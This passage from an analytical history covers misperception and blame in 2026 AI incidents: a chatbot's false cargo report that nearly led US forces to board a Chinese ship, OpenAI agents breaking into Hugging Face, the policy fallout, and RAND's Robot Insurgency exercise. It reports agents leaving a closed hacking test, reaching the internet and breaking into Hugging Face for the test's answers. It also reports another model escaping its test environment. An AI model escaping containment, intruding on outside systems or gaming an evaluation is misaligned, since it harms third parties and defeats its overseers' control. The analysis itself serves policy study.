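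Unlike the governments in the earlier cases, Anthropic could not order a strike or impose sanctions, so it had to persuade politicians, who had their own aims, to adopt the policies it wanted. It controlled most of the evidence, as the NSA did in 1964, but it had a product to sell and its rivals could check some of its work. Graham testified that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with other leading AI companies, which would have had good reason to expose an invented attack. A Google executive who testified beside him discussed the campaign without disputing it. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the attack, but it is much weaker evidence that the Chinese state was responsible.

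## The Chinese ship nearly boarded on a chatbot's error, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a military analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo, received a wrong answer and circulated it as intelligence. American forces were preparing to board the ship when officials found the mistake. Here an AI system produced the false belief itself, whereas in the hacking campaign that Anthropic reported, people used an AI system to break into networks and outsiders argued about who those people were. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September, and nearly everything known about it comes from CNN's anonymous sources.

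### What the sources described

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relied on four people familiar with the episode. According to them, the analyst's report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military at once began planning to intercept it. In CNN's account, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the four said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two and a third person said that military aircraft were in the air.

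Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees the American military's commando forces, had used AI to produce it, and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN wrote more cautiously that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked an armed conflict.

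CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN also did not say where the ship was headed, so it is only an inference that the supposed components were for Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude during the war through a targeting platform called Maven, but that does not show which system the analyst used.

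The Pentagon and the Special Operations headquarters in Hawaii did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. The core of the story is believable because four sources gave specific, overlapping details. But they may have drawn on the same internal account, and no named official or published document supports them.

The story also changed a little as other outlets repeated it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a Special Operations analyst discovered the use of AI, while in CNN's version the analyst wrote the report and other officials discovered the problem.

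### How the answer became intelligence

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest retelling of how the error spread. The analyst entered intelligence from the headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, or list of cargo, into the chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence from government databases and gave a wrong answer. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report and sent it out.

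Each step removed information that a sceptical reader would have needed. Combining the sources made it harder to see which of them, if any, pointed to nuclear components. A reader might assume that the intercepts and the public records agreed, when only the chatbot's inference linked them. Putting the chatbot's answer into the usual format then hid its origin. CNN's sources said that officials "found" AI had been involved, which suggests that the report did not make this clear.

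Research that Defense One (2026) summarised in March may help explain why the analyst didn't notice the error. Researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using chatbots spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, a pattern they called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence and confines them to ideas they already had. If the analyst suspected the ship from the start, a chatbot that tended to agree could have turned the suspicion into a finding. That would be a new route to motivated misperception, but nobody has published what the analyst asked.

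Commanders further up had a different problem, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formula for belief after an alarm can illustrate. Let μ be the chance, before any report arrives, that a given ship carries weapons components, and π the chance that an innocent ship gives rise to such a report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wartime commanders start at μ = 0.2 and treat the report as the work of a careful analyst, with π = 0.05. Then

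*p* = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83,

which is above the action threshold of 0.75 in the earlier example. If they knew it was an unchecked answer from a chatbot, with π = 0.4, the same calculation would give 0.38 and they should wait. The standard format led them to use the wrong π.

The probability also depends on what officers already expect. In peacetime, with μ at 0.05, even the trusted report would raise it to only 0.51. Officers fighting Iran had more reason than usual to expect weapons shipments, so a report of one seemed less in need of checking. The supposed cargo also meant there was more to gain by stopping the ship, and the more a commander expects to gain, the less certain he needs to be before acting seems worthwhile.

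No account explains what prompted the check that stopped the operation, or what officials compared the report with. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. The check may therefore have depended on somebody deciding to ask for the underlying intelligence. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

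### The intercepts of 1964

The closest historical parallel is the false report of a second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin. In both cases, analysts drew an alarming conclusion from fragments of information, and senior officials received it in an authoritative form.

| Step | August 1964 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Short intercepted messages in Vietnamese | Cargo data, intercepts and public information |
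| Error | The NSA reported two ships lost, where a field station had read two "comrades" | A chatbot misidentified the cargo |
| Combination | NSA staff joined two separate messages | The chatbot joined secret and public sources |
| Form in which leaders saw it | A translation of secret intelligence | A standard intelligence report |
| Reason to believe it | A real attack two days earlier | A war with Iran |
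| Check before acting | McNamara asked Admiral Sharp, who relied on the same translation | Officials examined how the analyst had produced the report |
| Result | Air strikes that night | Officials cancelled the boarding |

The outcomes differed mostly because officials in 2026 went back to the source before acting, whereas nobody in Washington in 1964 went back to the Vietnamese text. The 2026 officials may also have had an easier task, because a ship's manifest is a readable list of goods, while the 1964 intercepts needed a linguist who knew what the boats had been doing.

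AI can also reduce the number of people involved. Several groups handled the 1964 message, and one of them read it correctly. With a chatbot, one analyst can search the intelligence, interpret it and write the report. This saves a lot of time, but if nobody else handles the material, there may be nothing like the field station's translation to contradict the report.

### Applying the five tests

The United States already had a policy of keeping nuclear weapons from Iran, and boarding a ship that carried components for them would have served it. That is weak evidence of pretext, because the policy gave officials no reason to want an innocent ship searched. A clash with China would also have seriously damaged the president's effort to improve relations with Xi Jinping. In the threshold model, *D*, the value of boarding the ship regardless of what it carried, was probably negative.

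On the evidence they had at the time, the commanders reasonably took seriously what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, although an armed boarding of a Chinese ship called for closer scrutiny than they at first gave it. The analyst could have checked the chatbot's answer against the manifest data, but either did not or did so badly. As far as anyone knows, neither the analyst nor the commanders were dishonest. Officials did not suppress doubts, but they looked into them dangerously late.

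The officials dropped the operation once they knew the report was wrong, as people acting on an honest misperception should. The Maritime Executive reports that the ship continued its voyage. Dropping the operation was fairly easy, since no leader had yet publicly accused China and no one had died. Reversing course was harder for Johnson after the air strikes of August 1964.

The last test, whether the policy would have followed anyway, is the easiest to apply here, because nobody would have boarded the ship without the report. The false report was the whole incident, since there was no explosion or gunfire to interpret. Honest misperception fits the commanders well, and probably the analyst too, unless suspicion of the ship influenced the question put to the chatbot.

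### If the boarding had gone ahead

What would have happened if officials had found the mistake only after the boarding is conjecture, although a few precedents help.

The nearest precedent dates from 1993, when the United States accused the Chinese container ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of delay, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. The United States said it had acted in good faith and refused to apologise. China protested angrily but did not retaliate with force. A peaceful boarding in 2026 might have ended similarly. If the crew had resisted, or if Americans had killed Chinese sailors, the danger would have been far greater.

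Beijing would then have had to decide whether to believe that a chatbot had made a mistake. The explanation would have been true, but it could easily have sounded like Japan's claim in 1937 that poor visibility had caused the attack on the Panay. To prove it, the United States would have had to release the analyst's exchanges with the chatbot and some of the secret intelligence behind them, which it would have been very reluctant to do in wartime. Chinese officials who already expected American hostility might have concluded that Washington had wanted to search the ship and had invented the mistake afterwards.

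China's own interests would also have mattered. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported the episode two days after CNN and four days before Xi was due in Washington. It quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University on the risks of putting speed ahead of verification, and presented the near-boarding as a reason to cooperate on AI safety. This mild response to a plan to board a Chinese ship might have been much harsher if anyone had been hurt, or if Xi had not been about to visit.

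American officials would also have had new reasons to defend what they had done. They might have found other goods on board that broke sanctions and presented those as the justification, turning an honest misperception into a pretext.

In the same war the military did make an intelligence error that it discovered only after acting. In late February an American missile struck a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report that investigators found two main failures, an analyst's note that staff had missed and computer systems that did not exchange data. When Air Force Times wrote about the strike, people who had asked whether a human verified the target still had no official explanation. The military might have been just as slow to explain a mistaken boarding to Beijing.

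### The drive to adopt AI faster

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI Acceleration Strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force, and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to using AI. The memorandum introducing the strategy called for giving three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading AI models "at all classification levels". The strategy also included plans to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using GenAI.mil, the department's AI service.

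An analyst who puts classified material into a general-purpose system and then uses AI to write the report is doing much what Hegseth wanted staff to try. But nobody has shown that the strategy led this analyst to use a chatbot, and the analyst might have done so anyway. The Pentagon had principles requiring that military AI be traceable and reliable and that people exercise proper judgement over its use, but it had no common procedure for applying them to a report like this one. The previous summer, Clark (2025), a former intelligence officer with special operations units, had published a warning about overreliance on generative AI.

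The head of Special Operations Command, Admiral Frank Bradley, was among the more cautious commanders. Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026) quotes him as saying that troops "have to be very careful" about bringing AI into the use of lethal force. According to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), a Pentagon official answered that the aim was to help troops identify targets and strike them faster. In an August speech carried by Defense One (2026), Bradley said that AI had made once-impossible missions possible, and he blamed hostile users of simple AI tools for weakening leaders' confidence in digital information. In the ship's case, the false information came from an analyst in his own command.

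It is unclear whether policy changed after CNN's disclosure. The Pentagon may have tightened its rules for intelligence reports without announcing it. The military had known about the error since the spring, but in September CNN's sources still described no common standard for catching such mistakes. In mid-October Warner and Romansky (2026) argued in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* that the services and agencies still needed a common way to talk about military AI. The Pentagon's broader commitment to AI had survived a bitter dispute with one supplier, Anthropic, which the administration blacklisted in February for refusing to loosen limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in late October, in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, that the administration had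 since made deals with other AI companies that appeared to give it more control over how it used their models.

Supporters and critics of faster AI adoption could both cite the war's errors. The Decoder notes that AI is supposed to close the gaps that the school strike exposed, which supports adopting more of it. Critics can cite the near-boarding as a reason to have a person check an AI system's conclusions against the original intelligence before anyone acts on them. The two arguments are compatible, since an AI system can find a note that people forgot and still misread a ship's manifest. Officials who already wanted faster adoption would still find the school strike more useful, and the near-boarding had stayed secret for months.

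## Runaway AI agents and who was blamed, July to October 2026

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This intrusion was real, unlike the threat a chatbot had described that spring when it misread a Chinese ship's cargo. For five days the public did not know who was behind the intrusion. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which had been testing how well its models could hack. They were runaway agents, meaning AI agents that act on outside systems without anyone having authorised it.

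### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had got in through the systems that process datasets, stolen credentials and moved through several internal networks over a weekend. It attributed the whole campaign to an "autonomous AI agent system", which left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company said it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and that it had hired outside investigators and told law enforcement.

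The company had few clues to the intruder's identity. The agent seemed to run on a framework made for security research, but the company did not know which AI model powered it. The company thought someone might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an unrestricted open-weight model.

Most people who commented assumed that somebody had sent the agent. *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) referred throughout to "attackers" who had used it. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported the company's analysis that no human had started or directed the agent. Yet Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that his staff had probably caught it "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". He apparently pictured hackers who had released the agent and meant to come back for the results.

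None of these accounts named a state, and no official appears to have done so. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* noted that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack. The article mentioned state hackers and criminals only as people who would build such tools in future. In an August interview with CBS News (*Transcript*, 2026), Delangue said that victims of a cyberattack think of nation states and hacker groups. "We don't think about a company like OpenAI," he said.

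Someone who wanted to blame China could have put together the beginnings of a case. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3 only the week before, and Axios' sources said that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. The best open-weight models were Chinese, so if the attacker had used one, it might well have come from China. It is easy to confuse where a model was made with who used it, but the model's origin would have been little evidence of who the attacker was.

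Instead, the defenders used a Chinese model. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, responded on X that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do, and that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". He wrote this before anyone had identified the attacker, and his argument did not depend on who it was.

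Delangue's remark about nation states and hacker groups points to a kind of error that the earlier formula for belief after an alarm leaves out. That formula gives the probability that one rival is guilty. Investigators of a hacking case have to choose among several suspects, and they assign no probability to a suspect they haven't thought of.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a victim starts by giving a foreign state a probability of 0.3, criminals 0.65 and a runaway agent 0.05. The intruder then takes technical data and never asks for money. Say that 20 per cent of state intrusions would look like this, 5 per cent of criminal ones and 90 per cent of runaway agents. By Bayes's rule the state's share becomes

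0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.44,

and the runaway agent's rises to 0.33. If the victim had never considered runaway agents, the last term would drop out and the state's share would be 0.65. The evidence is the same in both calculations. Before July 2026 few investigators would have had a runaway agent on their list, and that alone would have made a state look guiltier.

### How OpenAI identified its own agents

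On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. According to OpenAI's later technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its own research systems on 19 July, linked to a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an account on another company's storage service, and they contacted Hugging Face again.

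The two companies then compared records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because it knew an intruder had taken them. It also reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its own investigation. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the intrusion.

The models had been working in a closed environment, and OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards against hacking to measure their maximum capabilities. They found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release played a larger role than the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

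OpenAI was lucky to find this out when it did. The alert of 19 July came six days after the break-in had ended and three days after Hugging Face had made it public. It was set off by an attack on OpenAI's own systems by agents that had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The announcement of 21 July said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which readers could easily take to mean the intrusion.

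Hugging Face might have reached OpenAI without this alert, because it had the server's name. But the name does not show who is controlling the server. Hackers often work through machines they have broken into, and OpenAI's agents had done the same, using other people's accounts on four outside services, one of them to relay traffic. An investigator following the trail could have stopped at an innocent account holder, or concluded that the same unknown hackers had also broken into OpenAI.

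Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the day before this announcement, OpenAI had publicly described a separate incident in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Nobody seems to have connected that incident with the search for Hugging Face's intruder.

This attribution is much firmer than Anthropic's accusation against China in 2025, because OpenAI was accusing itself and the records of two companies matched. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the agents' actions, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

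Outsiders knew less about why it had happened. In late July Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' full traces, the record of what the engineers had asked for and each step the agents took. It also asked for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Delangue told CBS that the traces would show whether a person, the surrounding system or the AI had made the mistake. OpenAI has since published a long account, but the company at fault chose which parts of the traces to include.

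### Controls, and not coming second

In late July, President Trump said in the Oval Office, with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the room, "We're looking at controls" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). In the same remarks, he said that China had "virtually no controls" and that he did not want restrictions to make America "come in second to China".

Neither the talk of controls nor the aim of leading China in AI was new. In June the administration had used export controls to block two Anthropic models for several weeks, after reports that users could bypass one model's safeguards against hacking. It had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. An executive order signed before Trump's remarks had set a deadline of 1 August for a framework on testing models before release. His aim of leading China was older still. The breach gave him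 a reason to mention controls, but he did not commit to any.

The story had also become exaggerated by the time it reached Mitchell. He wrote that the OpenAI model had conducted more than 17,000 "cyberattacks", but Hugging Face's log recorded more than 17,000 separate actions, most of them small steps in one intrusion.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. Lieu called it urgent legislation to deal with a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion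 and eight days before OpenAI admitted causing it.

The bill would require the largest developers to keep the technical means to stop their systems and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a system, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

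The bill fits the incident that its sponsors cited rather badly, for three reasons:

- It leaves out anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could reply that the exception covers only a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs.
- It applies to developers that make a system available to others. The model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype for internal use.
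- The Secretary can give an order only to a known developer. Between 16 and 20 July nobody in the government could have said whose agent to shut down.

The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), attributed the escape to GPT-5.6 Sol and did not mention the prototype, although OpenAI's statement two days earlier had mentioned both models. The public knew Sol's name, and Sol was the kind of released model the bill covers, so the omission made the incident a better argument for the bill, whether or not anyone intended that.

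None of this makes the incident a pretext. Lieu had a real earlier concern about the government's treatment of Anthropic's models in June. In an article defending the bill, he wrote that Washington had been forced to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument". He and Moran had also worried about AI systems escaping control before they knew that one had. People who warn of a kind of accident can reasonably cite it as evidence for their view when it happens. The weak fit between the bill and this accident does show that they neither wrote the bill to prevent it nor rewrote the bill to do so before introducing it.

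Four months later the bill had not passed. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who had by then been chosen to chair the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the session after the November elections.

### Older proposals with a new example

Other politicians also returned to earlier ideas. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed before OpenAI's announcement that companies submit their most powerful models to the NSA for testing before release. He said afterwards that the breach was "precisely why" the country needed such testing. Six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* shows that a draft with very similar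 audits was already circulating in June. That draft would also have required the largest developers to report accidents.

Delangue asked for mandatory disclosure of cyberattacks by AI agents. There was a bill on this subject too, Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Its text is dated 23 June, and GovInfo, the government's publications website, lists it as introduced on 25 June.

Delangue also asked for more open models, which suited his company's business. He had opposed restrictions on them before, but the breach gave him a much better example, since his staff had used an open model to investigate it. On 27 July Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the alliance mostly a lobbying effort, launched while the government was considering limits on open models. The column accepts that defenders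 need models that will examine attack code, and the breach supports this. But the column adds that a company can suspend a hacker's account on a closed model, while nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, and the breach is not evidence against that.

| Position after the breach | Who argued for it | Before OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Government power to order a shutdown | Lieu and Moran | Bill text dated 13 July |
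| Testing by the NSA before release | Warner | Already proposed |
| Independent audits | Six House members | In a bipartisan draft by June |
| Mandatory reporting | Delangue | In a bill of 25 June |
| More open models | Delangue, Nvidia | Delangue's existing view |
| Fewer limits on American models | Sacks | Argued by 20 July |
| Staying ahead of China | Trump | Administration policy |

The main gap the breach exposed was in oversight of models that nobody outside a company can use. Margaret Brennan, who interviewed Delangue for CBS, noted that the government reviewed models before release, while this attack had happened during development. Warner's proposal had the same limit, at least as he first made it, but after the breach he spoke of government agencies "having visibility throughout the process". Delangue instead concluded that holding back releases does not work. Both conclusions follow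 from the same fact, and each man reached the one that supported what he already wanted.

### Whether the alarm was overblown

Some people thought that politicians and the press were overreacting. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, collected readers' objections. One was that the attack was a marketing stunt to show off OpenAI's models. Critics had said much the same about Anthropic's hacking report in 2025. OpenAI's statement did say the incident showed "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and it invited security teams to apply for access to its models. But a company seeking publicity would be unlikely to confess to an intrusion that the victim had already reported to the police. The columnist allowed that OpenAI might gain something from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that any benefit outweighed the risk of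 an uncontrollable model that might attack other companies.

Other readers objected that software has no intentions, so there was no "rogue" AI to fear. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a more careful case against the word. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she called the "rogue" story the wrong one and a distraction from the real problem. Calling an AI system rogue can make its developer sound like a bystander. Delangue, whose company had suffered the attack, was also unwilling to describe the incident that way. He compared the agents to a dishwasher, which people leave running on its own and which floods the kitchen if they use the wrong product. He said engineers had built an autonomous system and made mistakes.

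The columnist answered that a developer can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them, which seems right. The argument made little difference to who was blamed, because both those who feared the agents and those who thought the fear exaggerated held OpenAI responsible.

### Cases across borders

Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so their dispute could not easily become one between states. Several later cases crossed borders. OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government service. Transluce, an AI research group, reported attempts on sites in the United States and Canada. On 16 October Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, also made an admission.

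The Australian case comes closest to the older incidents in this history, because a foreign company's agents had entered a government's system. If the developer had been unknown, Australian officials would have had to consider the states that usually spy on them as suspects. Because OpenAI was identified, the government was dealing with a company from an allied country, and such a company can apologise, pay and change its procedures without either state losing face.

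Tencent's position was more delicate because many American officials already distrusted Chinese AI companies. Officials had accused Chinese laboratories of copying American models on a large scale. The same claim to have lost control of an agent is harder to believe from a company in a rival country. Observers start with more suspicion (a higher μ), so ambiguous conduct looks worse to them, and an admission reduces suspicion only among people who believe it.

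The Hugging Face breach gave Chinese writers the reverse opportunity, because the agents that had run out of control were American. China's Ministry of State Security wrote about OpenAI's agents. Anthropic had said that the 2025 hackers' targets matched this ministry's interests. The Chinese press used the story in other ways, and EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) describes two reports. One, in *Science and Technology Daily* on 29 August, discussed how defenders could spot risky behaviour by groups of agents and limit the harm. The other emphasised GLM-5.2's part in the investigation. Reporting that a Chinese model had helped an American victim was good publicity and did not require accusing the United States of anything.

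A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argued that the breach was hard to reconcile with seeing Chinese models only as a danger, since an American model had attacked an American company and a Chinese one had helped the defence. The writer accepted that Chinese models could contain hidden weaknesses that someone could exploit later. The breach was no evidence for or against this, but it was awkward for officials who wanted to ban open models because the best ones were Chinese.

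### Why blame settled on companies

The five tests apply to three groups who dealt with the Hugging Face breach:

| Test | Hugging Face, 16 to 20 July | Members of Congress | The White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | Support for open models, which needed no particular culprit | Shutdown, audit, testing and reporting proposals | Leading China, with some testing of new models |
| Evidence at the time | A detailed log with no author | OpenAI's confession | OpenAI's confession and a briefing |
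| Treatment of doubts | Stated that the model was unknown | Lieu and Moran left out the prototype | Spoke for and against controls at once |
| Effect of correction | Accepted that OpenAI was responsible | Not tested | Not tested |
| Policy without the incident | Much the same | The same bills, with less attention | Much the same |

Hugging Face responded best. It published what it knew within days, separated its guesses from its findings and was ready to change its mind. If its staff really thought that hackers would return for the results, that was an honest misperception, and it lasted only until OpenAI contacted them. The politicians had little chance to misperceive anything, because they mostly spoke after the confession. They used the breach to promote existing policies, but it was relevant to most of those policies and they did not have to misstate its cause.

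In July 2026 OpenAI was at fault and also held the decisive records, and it came forward within a day of finding the evidence. It had good reasons to be quick. Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server and the police were involved, so silence might have looked like a cover-up a week later. In 1964, by contrast, only the NSA could read the intercepts that seemed to confirm an attack, and it defended its reading for years. The FBI needed almost seven years to trace the anthrax letters to a suspect in an American laboratory, who never confessed.

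The confession also came before anyone had accused a state, so no government had to withdraw a charge or explain a strike. Five days is a short time for an investigation, but Johnson ordered a reprisal less than a day after the reported attack in the Gulf of Tonkin. Hugging Face did not have to act that quickly, because its staff had already shut the intruder out.

The harm was also small. The intruder took internal data and credentials, but no one died. In the threshold model, a smaller injury reduces *B*, the gain from acting against a guilty state, while the loss from wrongly accusing an innocent one, *C*, stays the same. With *C* = 30 and no other interest in acting, cutting *B* from 10 to 2 raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.94, so a government would have to be almost certain before it accused anyone. A company could also meet Hugging Face's demand for traces and computing power, much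 as Russia could pay for the trawlers at Dogger Bank.

The states involved were not at war with one another. The United States and China were arguing about chips and copied models, while Australia and Canada are American allies. During the war with Iran, an unsupported claim about one ship had seemed plausible enough to start a military operation. In July there was some suspicion of China, but no comparable expectation of attack that would have made an unexplained intrusion look like the work of an enemy.

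No one with influence needed a foreign culprit, either. Lieu, Warner and Delangue could all use an American company's mistake to support their arguments, and Sacks's complaint about guardrails applied whoever the attacker was. Officials who wanted to punish Chinese AI companies were accusing them of copying that same month. An unexplained hack would have added little to that complaint, and this one soon had an explanation that did not involve China.

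## Who gets blamed in exercises and simulations of AI incidents

Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI identified its own agents within days. To learn how officials might respond to a more serious incident, researchers have invented attacks by AI systems and asked people to play ministers who don't yet know who is responsible. Other researchers have had AI models play the national leaders. The organisers know what caused the incident, can record how the players argue about it, and can run the same crisis again with different people.

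### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times from the spring of 2025 and published the results that October in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In each two-hour run, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the top officials who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former senior decision-makers, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

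At the start, players learn that a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody can say who is behind it. A week later in the game, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown.

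In all four runs the players argued over who was the likeliest culprit, because almost everything they wanted to do depended on it:

| Suspected culprit | Response the players favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall China elsewhere, for example near Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
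| Runaway AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

The players thought these responses ruled one another out. The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking Beijing for help with shutting down networks. The deaths and damage were the same in every version, so the choice between preparing for war and cooperating depended only on who the players thought was responsible. RAND did not give different groups different culprits, so this was not a controlled experiment. The players only discussed what they would do in each case and might act differently in a real crisis.

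RAND gives no count of whom the players suspected most. Its analysts put the discussion under the question "Who, Exactly, Did This? Was There Any PRC Involvement?", which names only the People's Republic of China. But the players had joined a series of exercises about artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical AI that could match people at any intellectual task. They therefore had more reason to think of a runaway agent than Hugging Face's staff did in July 2026.

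### Acting before the answer is known

The players also looked for what they called "no-regret" responses, steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that intruders might control, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

An extension of the threshold model shows when such steps are the best choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the only suspects are China, with probability *q*, and a runaway agent. Confronting China is worth 10 if it is guilty and −30 if it is innocent, as before. Cooperating with China is worth 10 if an agent is to blame and −20 if China is. Defensive steps are worth 2 either way. The expected values are then

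confront: 40*q* − 30; cooperate: 10 − 30*q*; defend: 2.

Defending is best whenever *q* is between about 0.27 and 0.80, so a government with mixed evidence has a safe course.

The players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if it was disruptive. In the model, the prospect of another attack makes defence alone less attractive. If defensive steps are worth −8 instead of 2, they are never the best choice. The government then confronts China when *q*, the probability that China is guilty, is above 0.57 and cooperates with it when *q* is lower. A cabinet that puts the probability at 0.60 prepares for war, while one with nearly the same evidence that puts it at 0.55 asks Beijing for help.

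The players' main request was for a faster way to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and they also wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They noted that most AI expertise was in private companies, so the government might need the developers' help. That could put the investigation partly in the hands of the company whose agent had escaped, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI held the decisive records.

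The players' other requests reflected the same uncertainty about China. They wanted military and other options to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis, and a private channel to Beijing, set up before any emergency, for discussing runaway AI. Once they learned that runaway agents were responsible, players in every run called for international cooperation that included China.

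The players changed course, as people should after an honest mistake, but the exercise made this easy. The organisers gave them the answer as confirmed fact, so they did not have to trust a company's word or a rival's denial. They also had not bombed or publicly accused anyone, whereas Johnson's officials in 1964 had done both within a day.

### Scenarios that include a foreign rival

RAND's players treated a foreign attack and a runaway AI as alternatives. In real life they could occur together, because a state might sabotage an AI laboratory or exploit an accident there.

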